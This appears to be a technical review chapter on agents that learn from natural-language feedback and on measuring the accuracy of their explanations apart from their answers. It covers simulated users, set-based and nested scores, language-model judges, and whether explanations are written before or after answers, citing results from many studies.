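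Li, Miller and colleagues then replaced the script with crowd workers, who wrote both the questions, now about films, and the feedback. The workers saw the correct answers and could use them as they liked. One told the learner, "That's a movie genre and not the name of the writer." The learner started with 1,000 labelled questions, on which it reached 33.3% accuracy. It then answered 10,000 more, and training on the workers' comments with the combined strategy raised its accuracy to 43.1% without any new rewards. Scripted yes-or-no comments on the same answers raised it to 38.2%, and scripted comments that included the correct answer raised it to 47.3%.

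In these experiments the teacher could comment only on an answer. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that shows its reasons so that a user can correct those instead. Asked whether a magnet can attract a penny, TeachMe answers yes, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe tries again, this time giving the reason that magnets attract copper, and the user marks that as false. Both corrections go into a memory that TeachMe searches when it gets a new question, while the underlying model stays the same. TeachMe then correctly answers that a magnet can't attract a copper pan.

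Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested this with a simulated user that supplied the main fact from a human-written explanation when an answer was wrong. It did nothing when the answer was right, on the assumption that the reasoning was right too. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set of science questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. But the researchers examined 50 answers that had changed from wrong to right and found that 12 relied on incoherent reasoning built around an irrelevant fact. A user that stays silent after every right answer will never correct such reasoning. The e-QRAQ user would comment on at least some of these cases, because it checks whether the agent had enough information even when the answer is right.

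Eight colleagues of the researchers then taught TeachMe in person. Each corrected its reasoning on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked topics on which TeachMe did poorly, which left plenty of room for improvement. Again, around a fifth of the newly correct answers they checked had bad reasoning behind them.

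People's comments also cover things that a script's author might not think of. For *Using Interactive Feedback to Improve the Accuracy and Explainability of Question Answering* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers rated a system's answers to questions about Covid-19 and explained their ratings. Some wrote that an answer covered online risks but not how to avoid them, or that it was correct but lacked detail. One wanted better grammar. A model trained on about 9,000 such items learned to write similar comments. These helped other people judge the answers, raising the share of correct ratings from 69.2% without comments to 81.7% with them. Like the e-QRAQ user's comments, they explain why an answer is good or bad, not how the system arrived at it.

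### Users played by language models

Language models can now write comments of this kind on almost any task, and forward prediction has returned with them. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had a large model criticise the attempts of a much smaller one. The small model trained on rewards for correct answers and, at the same time, learned to predict the criticism. If $x$ is the problem, $y$ the attempt and $c$ the criticism, the extra loss is

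$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

which is low when the small model would have criticised the attempt in the same way. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the small model solved 5.8% before training, 37.3% after training on rewards alone, and 88.0% when it also predicted the criticism. A model that fails nearly every puzzle rarely earns a reward, but every failed attempt brings a criticism to learn from. The gain was much smaller on a set of competition maths problems, from 52.6% to 56.7%.

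Song and colleagues also reduced the criticism to a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. They did this with a related method, which trains the model to give, on its first try, the answer it reached after the criticism. The method did worse with this reduced criticism on both the puzzles and the maths problems. Ten years earlier, Weston's networks had also done better with more informative replies.

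In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is closer to a scripted user because it is given the correct solution. It can be the same model as the student, since its advantage comes from having the solution and not from greater ability. It is instructed to guide the student without revealing the answer. To check this, Klissarov and colleagues searched the teacher's replies for the solution and had another model judge them. These checks flagged a leak in 0.3% of cases on average.

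After training on such dialogues about maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash also made better use of a teacher's feedback on other tasks. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on linguistic puzzles and from 33.3% to 37.0% on programming problems. A student that had also learned to predict the teacher's comments could criticise and correct its own work without a teacher. But the reward depended only on the final answer, so neither this study nor that of Song and colleagues shows whether the models' explanations improved.

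Researchers also use language models to play the customer when they test agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave the same 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative than people, volunteering details that people left out and politely changing course when the agent made a mistake, where people complained. They also tended to rate the conversations more favourably. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

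Such faults can be hard to detect. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent over others. Four published methods for judging simulators each detected at most six of the faults, and all four missed the favouritism. Some overall scores were even higher for users told to accept broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also designed those faults, so the measures may do less well on others.

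A script prevents most of this. It always gives the same reply to the same move, without bias, and its verdicts match the recorded truth as long as the rules are correct. Its author can also read the rules to see exactly what each reply reveals. In e-QRAQ, for example, the user reveals the correct answer only after the agent has committed to an answer and the episode is over. A language model with the truth in its prompt may do just as well, but the designer has to measure how often it does, and measure again after changing the model or the prompt.

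However, a script handles only the cases its author foresaw, in a few fixed phrases. Its scoring can also be too narrow. In the customer-service tasks, an automatic check tested whether the final database exactly matched the expected one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement may come from known errors in the benchmark. An exact check is much safer for a question about where Charles is, because that question has one correct answer.

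For story tasks, a designer could use the program to compute the verdict, the state and both scores, and use a language model only to vary the wording of the comments. A bad paraphrase could then mislead the agent during training, but it couldn't change the agent's scores.

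## Measuring explanation accuracy apart from answer accuracy

The scripted user can mark an answer as right or wrong, but an explanation that is a set can be partly right. In one episode from Rosenbaum and colleagues, Silvia and Maria are on the porch, then $V_0$ goes from the porch to the boudoir, and the agent is asked where Maria is. Maria may or may not be $V_0$, so the correct possible-answer set is {porch, boudoir}. An agent that output {porch, boudoir, cellar, attic} would be partly right, because its set contains both correct rooms and two wrong ones.

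### Comparing two sets

Call the correct set $T$ and the agent's set $E$. *Precision* is the share of the agent's set that is correct, and *recall* is the share of the correct set that the agent found:

$$P = \frac{|T \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T \cap E|}{|T|}$$

Here the precision is 0.5 and the recall is 1. The $F_1$ score combines them into a number that is high only when both are high:

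$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{1.5} \approx 0.67$$

*Exact match* is stricter. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

An agent that outputs only {porch} also gets an $F_1$ of 0.67, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. But this is a much worse mistake. The explanation implies that only one answer is possible, so a reader would take a guess for a certainty. The agent that listed four rooms has only understated what it knows, and the likely cost is an unnecessary question. A designer who cares about this difference can use the more general score

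$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

in which a $\beta$ above 1 gives more weight to recall. With $\beta = 2$, the four-room explanation scores 0.83 and {porch} scores 0.56. With $\beta = 0.5$, it's the other way round.

### Empty sets, averages and lucky guesses

Once the agent learns that $V_0$ is Silvia, no variables are relevant, so the correct set is empty. Recall is then zero divided by zero, which leaves $F_1$ undefined. Rosenbaum and colleagues report F-scores of 0.9 for possible answers and 0.09 for relevant variables, but don't state how they handled these turns. The problem affects only the relevant-variable score, because the set of possible answers always contains at least one room.

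When the true set is empty, a reasonable convention is to give 1 if the agent's set is also empty and 0 if it isn't. Leaving these turns out would be worse, because every properly solved episode ends with one, and the score wouldn't penalize an agent that keeps listing variables it no longer needs. However, under this convention, an agent that always outputs the empty set averages 0.5 on problems that take one query, because it is right on one of the two turns.

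The method of averaging can matter just as much. Suppose one explanation has a single correct item, which the agent finds, and another has nine, of which the agent finds one. If the agent adds no wrong items, the $F_1$ scores are 1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.6. If the designer instead pools the items from both explanations, the agent has found two of ten, and $F_1$ is 0.33. Yang and colleagues score each HotpotQA question and then average over the questions. In a dialogue, averaging over turns gives long episodes more weight, so it's usually fairer to average within each episode first.

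These numbers mean little without a baseline. Maria's story mentions five rooms, and an agent that lists all five without reading the story gets an $F_1$ of 0.57, not far below the 0.67 above. *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021) found that 60.0% of the supporting facts in HotpotQA's training set are the first sentences of their passages, so an agent that identified the right passages and always cited their first sentences would find 60% of those facts.

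Random guessing is often too weak a baseline. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examines 116 runs of AI science agents to find the step where each first went wrong. Picking a step at random finds the error about 7% of the time, but always picking the first step finds it 68.1% of the time. Answer accuracy should likewise be compared with the score from always giving the same answer. On the arithmetic problems of Puduppully and colleagues, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 22, always answering zero scores about 15%.

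### Reporting the two scores together

Suppose an agent plays 100 episodes, and the designer counts an explanation as right only if it matches exactly.

| | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Answer wrong** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Answer accuracy is 80% and explanation accuracy is 65%. The answer and explanation are both right in 60% of episodes, so 75% (60/80) of right answers have a right explanation.

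Answer accuracy includes the 20 episodes in which the agent gave a right answer but a wrong explanation, and explanation accuracy includes five episodes with a wrong answer. Together, the two accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 45 to 65 episodes in which both outputs are right, so the share of right answers with a right explanation could be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

The 60% figure for getting both right doesn't show whether the agent's problem is its answers or its explanations. The 75% doesn't show how often the agent answers correctly, since an agent with only four right answers, three of them correctly explained, would get the same figure. It is also based on only 80 episodes, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 83%. Publishing the four counts avoids these problems and lets readers calculate whichever figure they need. For example, the answer is right in 92% of episodes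 with a right explanation and in 57% of those with a wrong one, so a right explanation is evidence of a right answer here.

Language models sometimes give a right answer with a wrong explanation. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures to carry out and checked their intermediate steps. For seven of the models, between 12% and 20% of all examples had a correct final answer despite an incorrect step.

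### HotpotQA's joint score

Counting both outputs as right or wrong gives no partial credit. Yang and colleagues' joint score does. For each question, it multiplies the precision of the answer, measured on its words, by the precision of the supporting facts, and does the same for recall:

$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}} P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_{\text{joint}} = \frac{2 P_{\text{joint}} R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

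The joint score is high only when an agent gets both the answer and the supporting facts right on the same question. An agent that gets only the answers right on half the questions, and only the supporting facts right on the other half, scores 50% on each but 0 jointly. Yang and colleagues' own model had an $F_1$ of 58.3% for answers and 66.7% for supporting facts, but a joint $F_1$ of 40.9%.

The exact-match figures better show how often right answers come with wrong explanations. The model's answer matched exactly on 44.4% of questions, and both outputs matched on 11.6%, so only about a quarter of its exactly right answers came with exactly the right facts. This share was much higher by 2019, when *Select, Answer and Explain* listed a model called QFE with 53.7% for answers and 35.4% for both, or about two thirds.

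Exact match is a harsh measure when people wrote the labels. When Yang and colleagues scored crowd workers against each other, the workers reached only 52.3% on joint exact match, but 82.6% on joint $F_1$. The workers disagreed more about the supporting facts than about the answers. The structured explanations of Lamm and colleagues have a similar limit. Annotators who agreed that an explanation was possible still reached an $F_1$ of only 84.1% against each other on which phrases refer to the same thing.

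Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, object to the joint score partly because it gives credit to useless explanations. In their example, a system answers correctly and cites two facts, only one of them relevant. The joint $F_1$ is 0.5, although the fact that contains the answer is missing and a reader can't check the answer. This is a fair criticism of any score that counts all facts equally.

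Schuff and colleagues also object that the joint score is zero when an explanation shows clearly why the agent gave its wrong answer, but the score measures correctness, not faithfulness. They propose two scores for how closely the explanation and answer are connected, one based on removing facts and one on where the answer is located. Their models had slightly lower joint $F_1$ scores than the model they started from (49.0% to 50.7%, compared with 52.5%), but in a user study the models helped people judge more accurately whether an answer was correct.

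### Nested scores in a story task

Some explanations have several layers, and a designer can require each layer to be right before giving credit for the next. *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) does this with pairs of short stories written by crowd workers. In one pair, Ann sits in a chair, unplugs the telephone, picks up a pencil and opens a book. She then writes in the book in one version and hears the telephone ring in the other. The agent must choose the more plausible story, identify the two conflicting sentences in the other, and give the physical states behind the conflict. Here, the telephone has no power after sentence 2 but needs power to ring in sentence 5.

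*Accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the agent chooses the right story. *Consistency* is the share for which it also identifies the right sentences, and *verifiability* is the share for which it also gets the physical states right. No measure can exceed the one before it, and the drop from one to the next is the share of pairs that meet the first standard but not the second.

These are results on the test set, in %:

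| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.5 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa (2021) | 72.9 | 19.1 | 9.1 |
| CGLI (2022) | 94.1 | 77.3 | 28.0 |
| Breakpoint (2022) | 80.6 | 53.8 | 32.4 |
| FCGLI-HAR (2023) | 94.3 | 75.4 | 41.1 |

In 2021, only about one in eight of RoBERTa's correct choices had fully correct evidence. When Storks and colleagues trained RoBERTa only to choose the story, it reached up to 97% accuracy, higher than any accuracy in the table, but it produced no evidence to score.

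In *From Heuristic to Analytic*, Zhang, Storks and colleagues (2023) raised verifiability with FCGLI-HAR, which discards the plausible story, finds the conflicting sentences in the other, discards the rest, and only then predicts the physical states. Prompting the language model LLaMA to work in this order, on a simplified version of the test, lowered its accuracy from 70.4% to 55.6% but raised its verifiability from 14.8% to 35.2%. If only accuracy had been measured, the method would have looked like a failure.

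Nested scoring gives an agent no credit for a lower layer if it fails at a higher one, so the score can leave out what the agent got right. On 31.1% of the validation pairs, RoBERTa predicted the right physical states in the conflicting sentences but didn't detect the conflict. A developer would benefit from knowing that the model had trouble combining the states, not predicting them. Each layer therefore also needs its own score.

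Newer language models show a similar drop on an Italian dataset that was built in the same way but has the model judge one story at a time. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports 87.6% accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and finds that models had the most trouble with physical states. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, report 65.3% consistency and 36.4% verifiability for the same model. These two percentages appear to be shares of the 239 implausible stories, while accuracy covers all 356. On a Basque translation of the dataset, the model scored 84.8% for accuracy, 47.7% for consistency and 26.8% for verifiability. Latxa, a version trained further on Basque text, had lower accuracy on the translation (81.5%) but higher verifiability (30.5%).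 Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

### Explanations in free text

Sets and labelled states are easy to compare, but ordinary sentences aren't. If the simulator's reason is that Maria can't be in the boudoir, an agent might write "Silvia was the one who left the porch", which is a good explanation but shares few words with the simulator's. Or it might write that Maria *can* be in the boudoir, which is wrong but uses nearly all the same words.

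Measures based on word overlap make this mistake. The best known, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. *e-ViL* (2021) compared several automatic measures with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations about images. The highest correlation was only 0.293, and on one dataset BLEU and two similar measures had no significant correlation with the ratings. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that people approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, had the same problem to a lesser extent. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites evidence that BLEURT, a measure trained to predict human ratings, also correlates with them more closely than BLEU does.

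A more reliable method is to translate the explanation into a formal notation and let a program check each step. *LogicGraph* (2026) uses a language model for the translation and a theorem prover for the checking. Its verdicts on whole proofs agreed with human experts about 95% of the time. Language models that were given a reference solution and judged the proofs directly agreed with the experts 71% to 84% of the time. *VeryTrace* (2026) combines the two methods. It turns a trace into explicit changes of state, which a program checks, and uses language models to audit the rest. It also works on CLUTRR, a set of short stories about family relationships.

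Program checks can be wrong too. Puduppully and colleagues' checker ignores whether a step adds or multiplies, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer. Programs can also reject correct work. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a rule-based grader of maths answers with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses and examined 40 of their 127 disagreements. The rule-based grader couldn't parse the answer in 22 of these 40, and it was wrong in 21 of those 22, often because the same value was written in a different form. The researchers kept the grader anyway because its results are repeatable and open to inspection.

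The reference answers may be wrong too. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed cases that six physics benchmarks had marked as errors. Faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of these cases, and the published scores had substantially understated what the models could do.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge any explanation without a special notation, but the share of cases in which it agrees with a more trusted grader can be misleading. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a program and a language model each decided whether an agent's answers had support in the information its tools had returned. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 cases, which seems respectable. But the program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and two graders who accepted answers at these rates at random would agree 75.4% of the time, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's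 kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Judges can agree closely with people on simple questions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge decided whether a trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 traces, the judge's kappa with each of two people was 0.94, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.96. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found a kappa of 0.48 on a vaguer question, whether an agent's plan for validating its explanation was sound. People also agreed less with each other on that question, so the judge doesn't fully account for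 the lower kappa.

Grading whole solutions is harder still. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), each judge gave the same mark as the experts on at most 38% of human-written solutions, and the judges were often too lenient about gaps in the logic.

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three language models as judges of reasoning. They took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. When the models judged just that step, with the preceding ones as context, they caught 83% to 95% of the bad steps. Given the whole solution, they identified the exact step in only 56% to 68% of cases. They also reported an error in 40% to 55% of the untouched solutions, so much of their apparent success came from a tendency to report errors whether or not there were any. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle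 portion of a solution, the models still gave it around 3 out of 4 for completeness. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may be better.

A scripted user can make the judge's job easier by supplying the correct explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used a judge this way to compare generated explanations with the expected ones. The judge and a person each looked at 100 pairs of explanations and decided which was better, or that neither was. They agreed on 64 pairs and made opposite choices on only three.

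If a judge scores the answer and the explanation in the same prompt, a fluent explanation may raise the score of a wrong answer, and the two scores will no longer be separate. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate attempts at persuasion. The judge should therefore compare the explanation with the ground truth in a separate prompt, and a program should check the answer.

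### Choosing a measure

For a new story task, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. If possible, ask for an explanation with only one correct value, such as the possible-answer set, and use exact match. Add precision and recall to show what kind of mistakes the agent makes.
2. If one kind of mistake is more costly, choose $\beta$ accordingly. Settle the rule for empty sets and the method of averaging before looking at any results.
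3. Score some agents that don't read the story, including one that lists everything, one that lists nothing and one that always gives the most common explanation.
4. If the explanation is a trace, have a program check the steps, and read a sample of the traces it accepts and rejects.
5. Use a language model as a judge only for what a program can't check. Give it the correct explanation, test it on both planted errors and untouched explanations, and report its kappa with people.
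6. Publish the four counts of right and wrong answers and explanations, along with any combined score.

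## Supervised training on answers and explanations together

Rosenbaum and colleagues tested whether one network can learn to act and explain at the same time. They kept the end-to-end memory network's usual output for the action, which is either a query or an answer, and added a small two-layer network that produces the explanation from the combined results of all the hops. Neither output is an input to the other, so the network can't adjust its explanation to fit the chosen action.

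### The target and the loss

The explanation output is a vector with one number for each word in the vocabulary. Rosenbaum and colleagues built its target from *one-hot codes*, vectors with a 1 at the position of one word and 0 everywhere else. The target is the sum of the codes for all the words in the correct set $T$:

$$x_e = \sum_{w \in T} \mathrm{onehot}(w)$$

If Maria could be on the porch or in the boudoir, the target is 1 for "porch" and "boudoir" and 0 for every other word.

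The loss adds an error for the action to an error for the explanation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \hat{p}(a^*) + \lVert x_e - \hat{x}_e \rVert^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, or logarithmic loss, for the correct action $a^*$. The second is the sum of the squared differences between the target and the network's explanation output $\hat{x}_e$. Suppose the network gives the correct action a probability of 0.25 and outputs 0.8 for "porch", 0.4 for "boudoir" and 0.1 for "cellar". The loss is then 1.39 + (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) = 1.80.

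During testing, the explanation consists of every word whose output is above 0.5, which here is only "porch". Rosenbaum and colleagues tried other thresholds, including the average of the output vector, and found that 0.5 worked best.

### What the network learned

They gave the network supervised training on the state explanations only, for 50 rounds of 1,000 problems each, once with possible answers and once with relevant variables. The results were very different:

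| Explanation | F-score | Effect on learning the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 0.9 | None |
| Relevant variables | 0.09 | About four times slower |

The network was also much better at answering than at asking. Its answers were right more than 90% of the time, but only about half of its queries were about a relevant variable. Rosenbaum and colleagues connect the two results by arguing that an agent needs to know the possible answers to decide whether it can answer yet, and the relevant variables to decide what to ask. They conclude that the quality of the explanations "strongly correlates" with the quality of the predictions.

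This conclusion rests on two kinds of explanation, one that the network gave well and had the matching skill for, and one that it gave badly and lacked the matching skill for. Two points can't establish a correlation, and the two kinds also differ in other ways. For example, the set of relevant variables is often empty, while the set of possible answers never is. Showing a correlation across episodes would require counting how often the action and the explanation were right together. If each is right on 90 of 100 turns and the two are independent, both will be right on about 81, and a correct explanation would be no evidence that the action was correct.

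### The effect of the threshold

Part of the poor score for relevant variables may come from combining squared error with a fixed threshold, a possibility that Rosenbaum and colleagues don't discuss. The expected squared error is lowest when each output equals the probability that the word belongs in the set. Suppose exactly one of three variables is relevant and the network has no idea which. If it outputs $z$ for each, the expected error per variable is

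$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-z)^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}z^2$$

which is lowest at $z = 1/3$. All three outputs are then below 0.5, so the explanation names no variable and its $F_1$ is 0. Listing all three would give a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.5. Replacing the squared error with a cross-entropy for each word wouldn't help, because that loss is also lowest at the true probability.

The action output doesn't have this problem, since the network can ask about the variable with the highest probability even if that probability is only a third. This may be why the network asked about a relevant variable half the time but hardly ever named one in its explanation.

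The threshold probably doesn't fully explain these results. In this example, using the average of the output vector as the threshold would include all three variables, yet Rosenbaum and colleagues found that 0.5 worked better. They don't say whether that was true for both kinds of explanation. Precision for relevant variables was also about as low as recall. Unless turns with an empty explanation counted as zero, the network must have included many wrong variables as well as missing right ones.

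### Language models that imitate a classifier

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) ran a similar test in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, using five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to imitate simple classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes through a known series of steps. Like a story simulator, the classifier supplies the correct answer and every step towards it.

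The first of the three classifiers was a logistic regression, which multiplies each of eight input numbers by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. The second was a decision tree, seven levels deep, that compares two numbers with a series of thresholds. The third was a decision tree for approving mortgages. Its inputs came from real applications, and its explanations were in English, such as that the applicant's income is below $110,000.

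Cahlik and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 inputs per classifier in three ways. With separate training, one copy of the model learned to answer and another to explain. With joint training, one model learned both and produced whichever output the user requested. In the third, the joint model first wrote a short reasoning sequence containing the intermediate results, then used it to produce the answer and the explanation independently of each other. For a mortgage application, this sequence could be as short as "1,0,0,0,1".

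These are the results for one of the models, Mistral 7B, on 200 test inputs (in %):

| Classifier and training | Answers right | Explanations right | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, separate | 83.0 | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Logistic regression, joint | 55.5 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Logistic regression, joint with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decision tree, separate | 53.0 | 98.5 | 51.5 |
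| Decision tree, joint | 50.0 | 99.5 | 50.5 |
| Decision tree, joint with reasoning | 84.5 | 84.0 | 99.5 |
| Mortgages, separate | 85.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Mortgages, joint | 81.0 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Mortgages, joint with reasoning | 98.5 | 98.5 | 100 |

An explanation counts as right in the middle column if it ends with the correct class, even if some of its steps are wrong. The scores in that column are high because the model writes out each intermediate result and can use it to calculate the next. To answer directly, the model has to do the whole calculation before writing anything.

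Learning to explain didn't help the models answer. On the logistic regression, joint training lowered answer accuracy for four of the five models, in two cases by more than 25 percentage points. The jointly trained Mistral 7B's explanations led to the right class every time, so they would not have warned a designer that the model contradicted them in 44.5% of cases when asked for the answer alone.

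The reasoning sequence brought the two outputs into agreement, but it made the explanations less accurate on the decision tree. Across the five models, 97.5% to 99.5% of explanations ended in the right class after joint training, compared with 71.5% to 87.5% with the sequence. Cahlik and colleagues think the sequence was too brief for the model to calculate reliably. For Llama 3 8B, the sequence was right 99.5% of the time at the first decision and 74.5% at the seventh, and the explanation repeated every decision in it, including the wrong ones. The accuracy of the sequence therefore limits the accuracy of both outputs.

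Cahlik and colleagues also randomly changed decisions in the sequence, and almost all the changes carried over to both the answer and the explanation. This is good evidence that the models use the sequence. However, the changes included the final class at the end of the sequence, so the answer may depend only on that digit and not on the steps before it.

### Explanation before or after the answer

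A language model writes one word at a time and can use everything it has already written, so the order of the answer and the explanation determines which can influence the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes predict-then-explain models, explain-then-predict models and models that learn both outputs together.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared the first two designs on a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote explanations for the correct labels. One explanation was that someone holding a stick can't be empty-handed, because holding a stick requires a hand.

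A network that chose the label first and then explained it reached 83.96% accuracy, almost the same as a network that gave no explanations (84.01%). But when its label was right, only 34.7% of its explanations were correct. In the other design, one network wrote an explanation and a second network chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy fell to 81.6%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 49.8%, or 64.3% with a better explanation network. The order may not be the only cause of the rise, because Camburu and colleagues selected the first network for its labels and the others for their explanations.

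They also showed that explanations are worth training because shortcuts produce correct explanations much less often than correct labels. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting words that tend to go with a particular label. A similar network produced correct explanations for only about 7 of the 100 pairs.

Newer studies with language models have mostly found that putting the explanation before the answer lowers accuracy on tasks that need little calculation. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models to predict from health records who would develop dementia within five years. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, used five kinds of Chinese-language task, including reading comprehension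 and topic classification. The table compares training on answers alone with training on explanations placed before or after the answer. The dementia scores are the probability, in %, that the model ranks a random person who later develops dementia above a random control. The other scores are accuracies or similar measures.

| Task and model | Answer only | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
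| Sentence pairs, 2018 network | 84.0 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Dementia, Qwen3-8B | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Language tasks, Qwen1.5 0.5B | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Language tasks, Qwen1.5 7B | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| Language tasks, Qwen1.5 32B | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 |

Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause in the dementia study. A clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, and showing a few to untrained models as examples improved those models' predictions. Su and colleagues point instead to the fact that a language model wrote the explanations after seeing the correct label, so each one was written to support a known outcome. During training, the model always reads such an explanation before predicting the label, but during testing it has to write its own without knowing the outcome and then rely on it.

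Earlier results show how much such explanations reveal about the answer. Camburu and colleagues' second network identified the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected human explanations for multiple-choice questions in a dataset called CoS-E. A classifier given these explanations with the questions, in both training and testing, reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 63.8% without them. The people who wrote the explanations knew the answers, and 58% of the explanations contained the right answer word for word.

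Rajani and colleagues then trained a language model to write explanations without seeing the answer. The classifier reached 72.6% accuracy when given these explanations, compared with 65.5% when it was given human explanations only during training. However, on a harder version of the questions with five choices instead of three, the generated explanations lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 55.7%, while using human explanations only in training raised it to 58.2%. Many of the generated explanations contained the right answer, but the classifier didn't use it.

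Explaining first clearly helps when the answer requires several steps. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks with and without an explanation before the answer. The explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on each of the four maths datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. The harm disappeared when they replaced the explanations with blank filler of the same length, so the content of the explanations had caused it. They also examined 100 cases in which only the model trained on explanations was wrong. In 98 of them the explanation was at fault, usually because it was illogical. In the other two, the model drew the wrong conclusion from a sound explanation.

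The same training can also change whether models do better when they answer first or explain first. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, asked models whether an image supports a sentence. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much better at detecting contradictions when it explained first ($F_1$ of 79.2% versus 52.1%). After training on both orders, it was slightly better when it answered first (88.4% versus 87.4%). The effect of order is less predictable for models not trained on the task. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), order significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of answering first, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

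A story like Mary's needs only one fact, so answering first should not reduce accuracy. Joe's story requires the agent to work through several possibilities, so a trace before the answer is more likely to help. Explaining first also lowers scores less as models get larger. Shi and colleagues compared the two ways of answering in models that had learned both. Explaining first lowered the average score by 11.5 points in the smallest model and by 3.7 in the largest, which is far smaller than today's leading models.

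### Weighting the two losses

An explanation usually contains many more words than an answer, so if the loss is averaged over all the words, the answer has little effect on it. For example, with a one-word answer and a 99-word explanation, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.25 to 0.9 lowers the answer's loss by 1.28 but the average by only 0.013. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) describes this as the reasoning loss drowning out a wrong answer.

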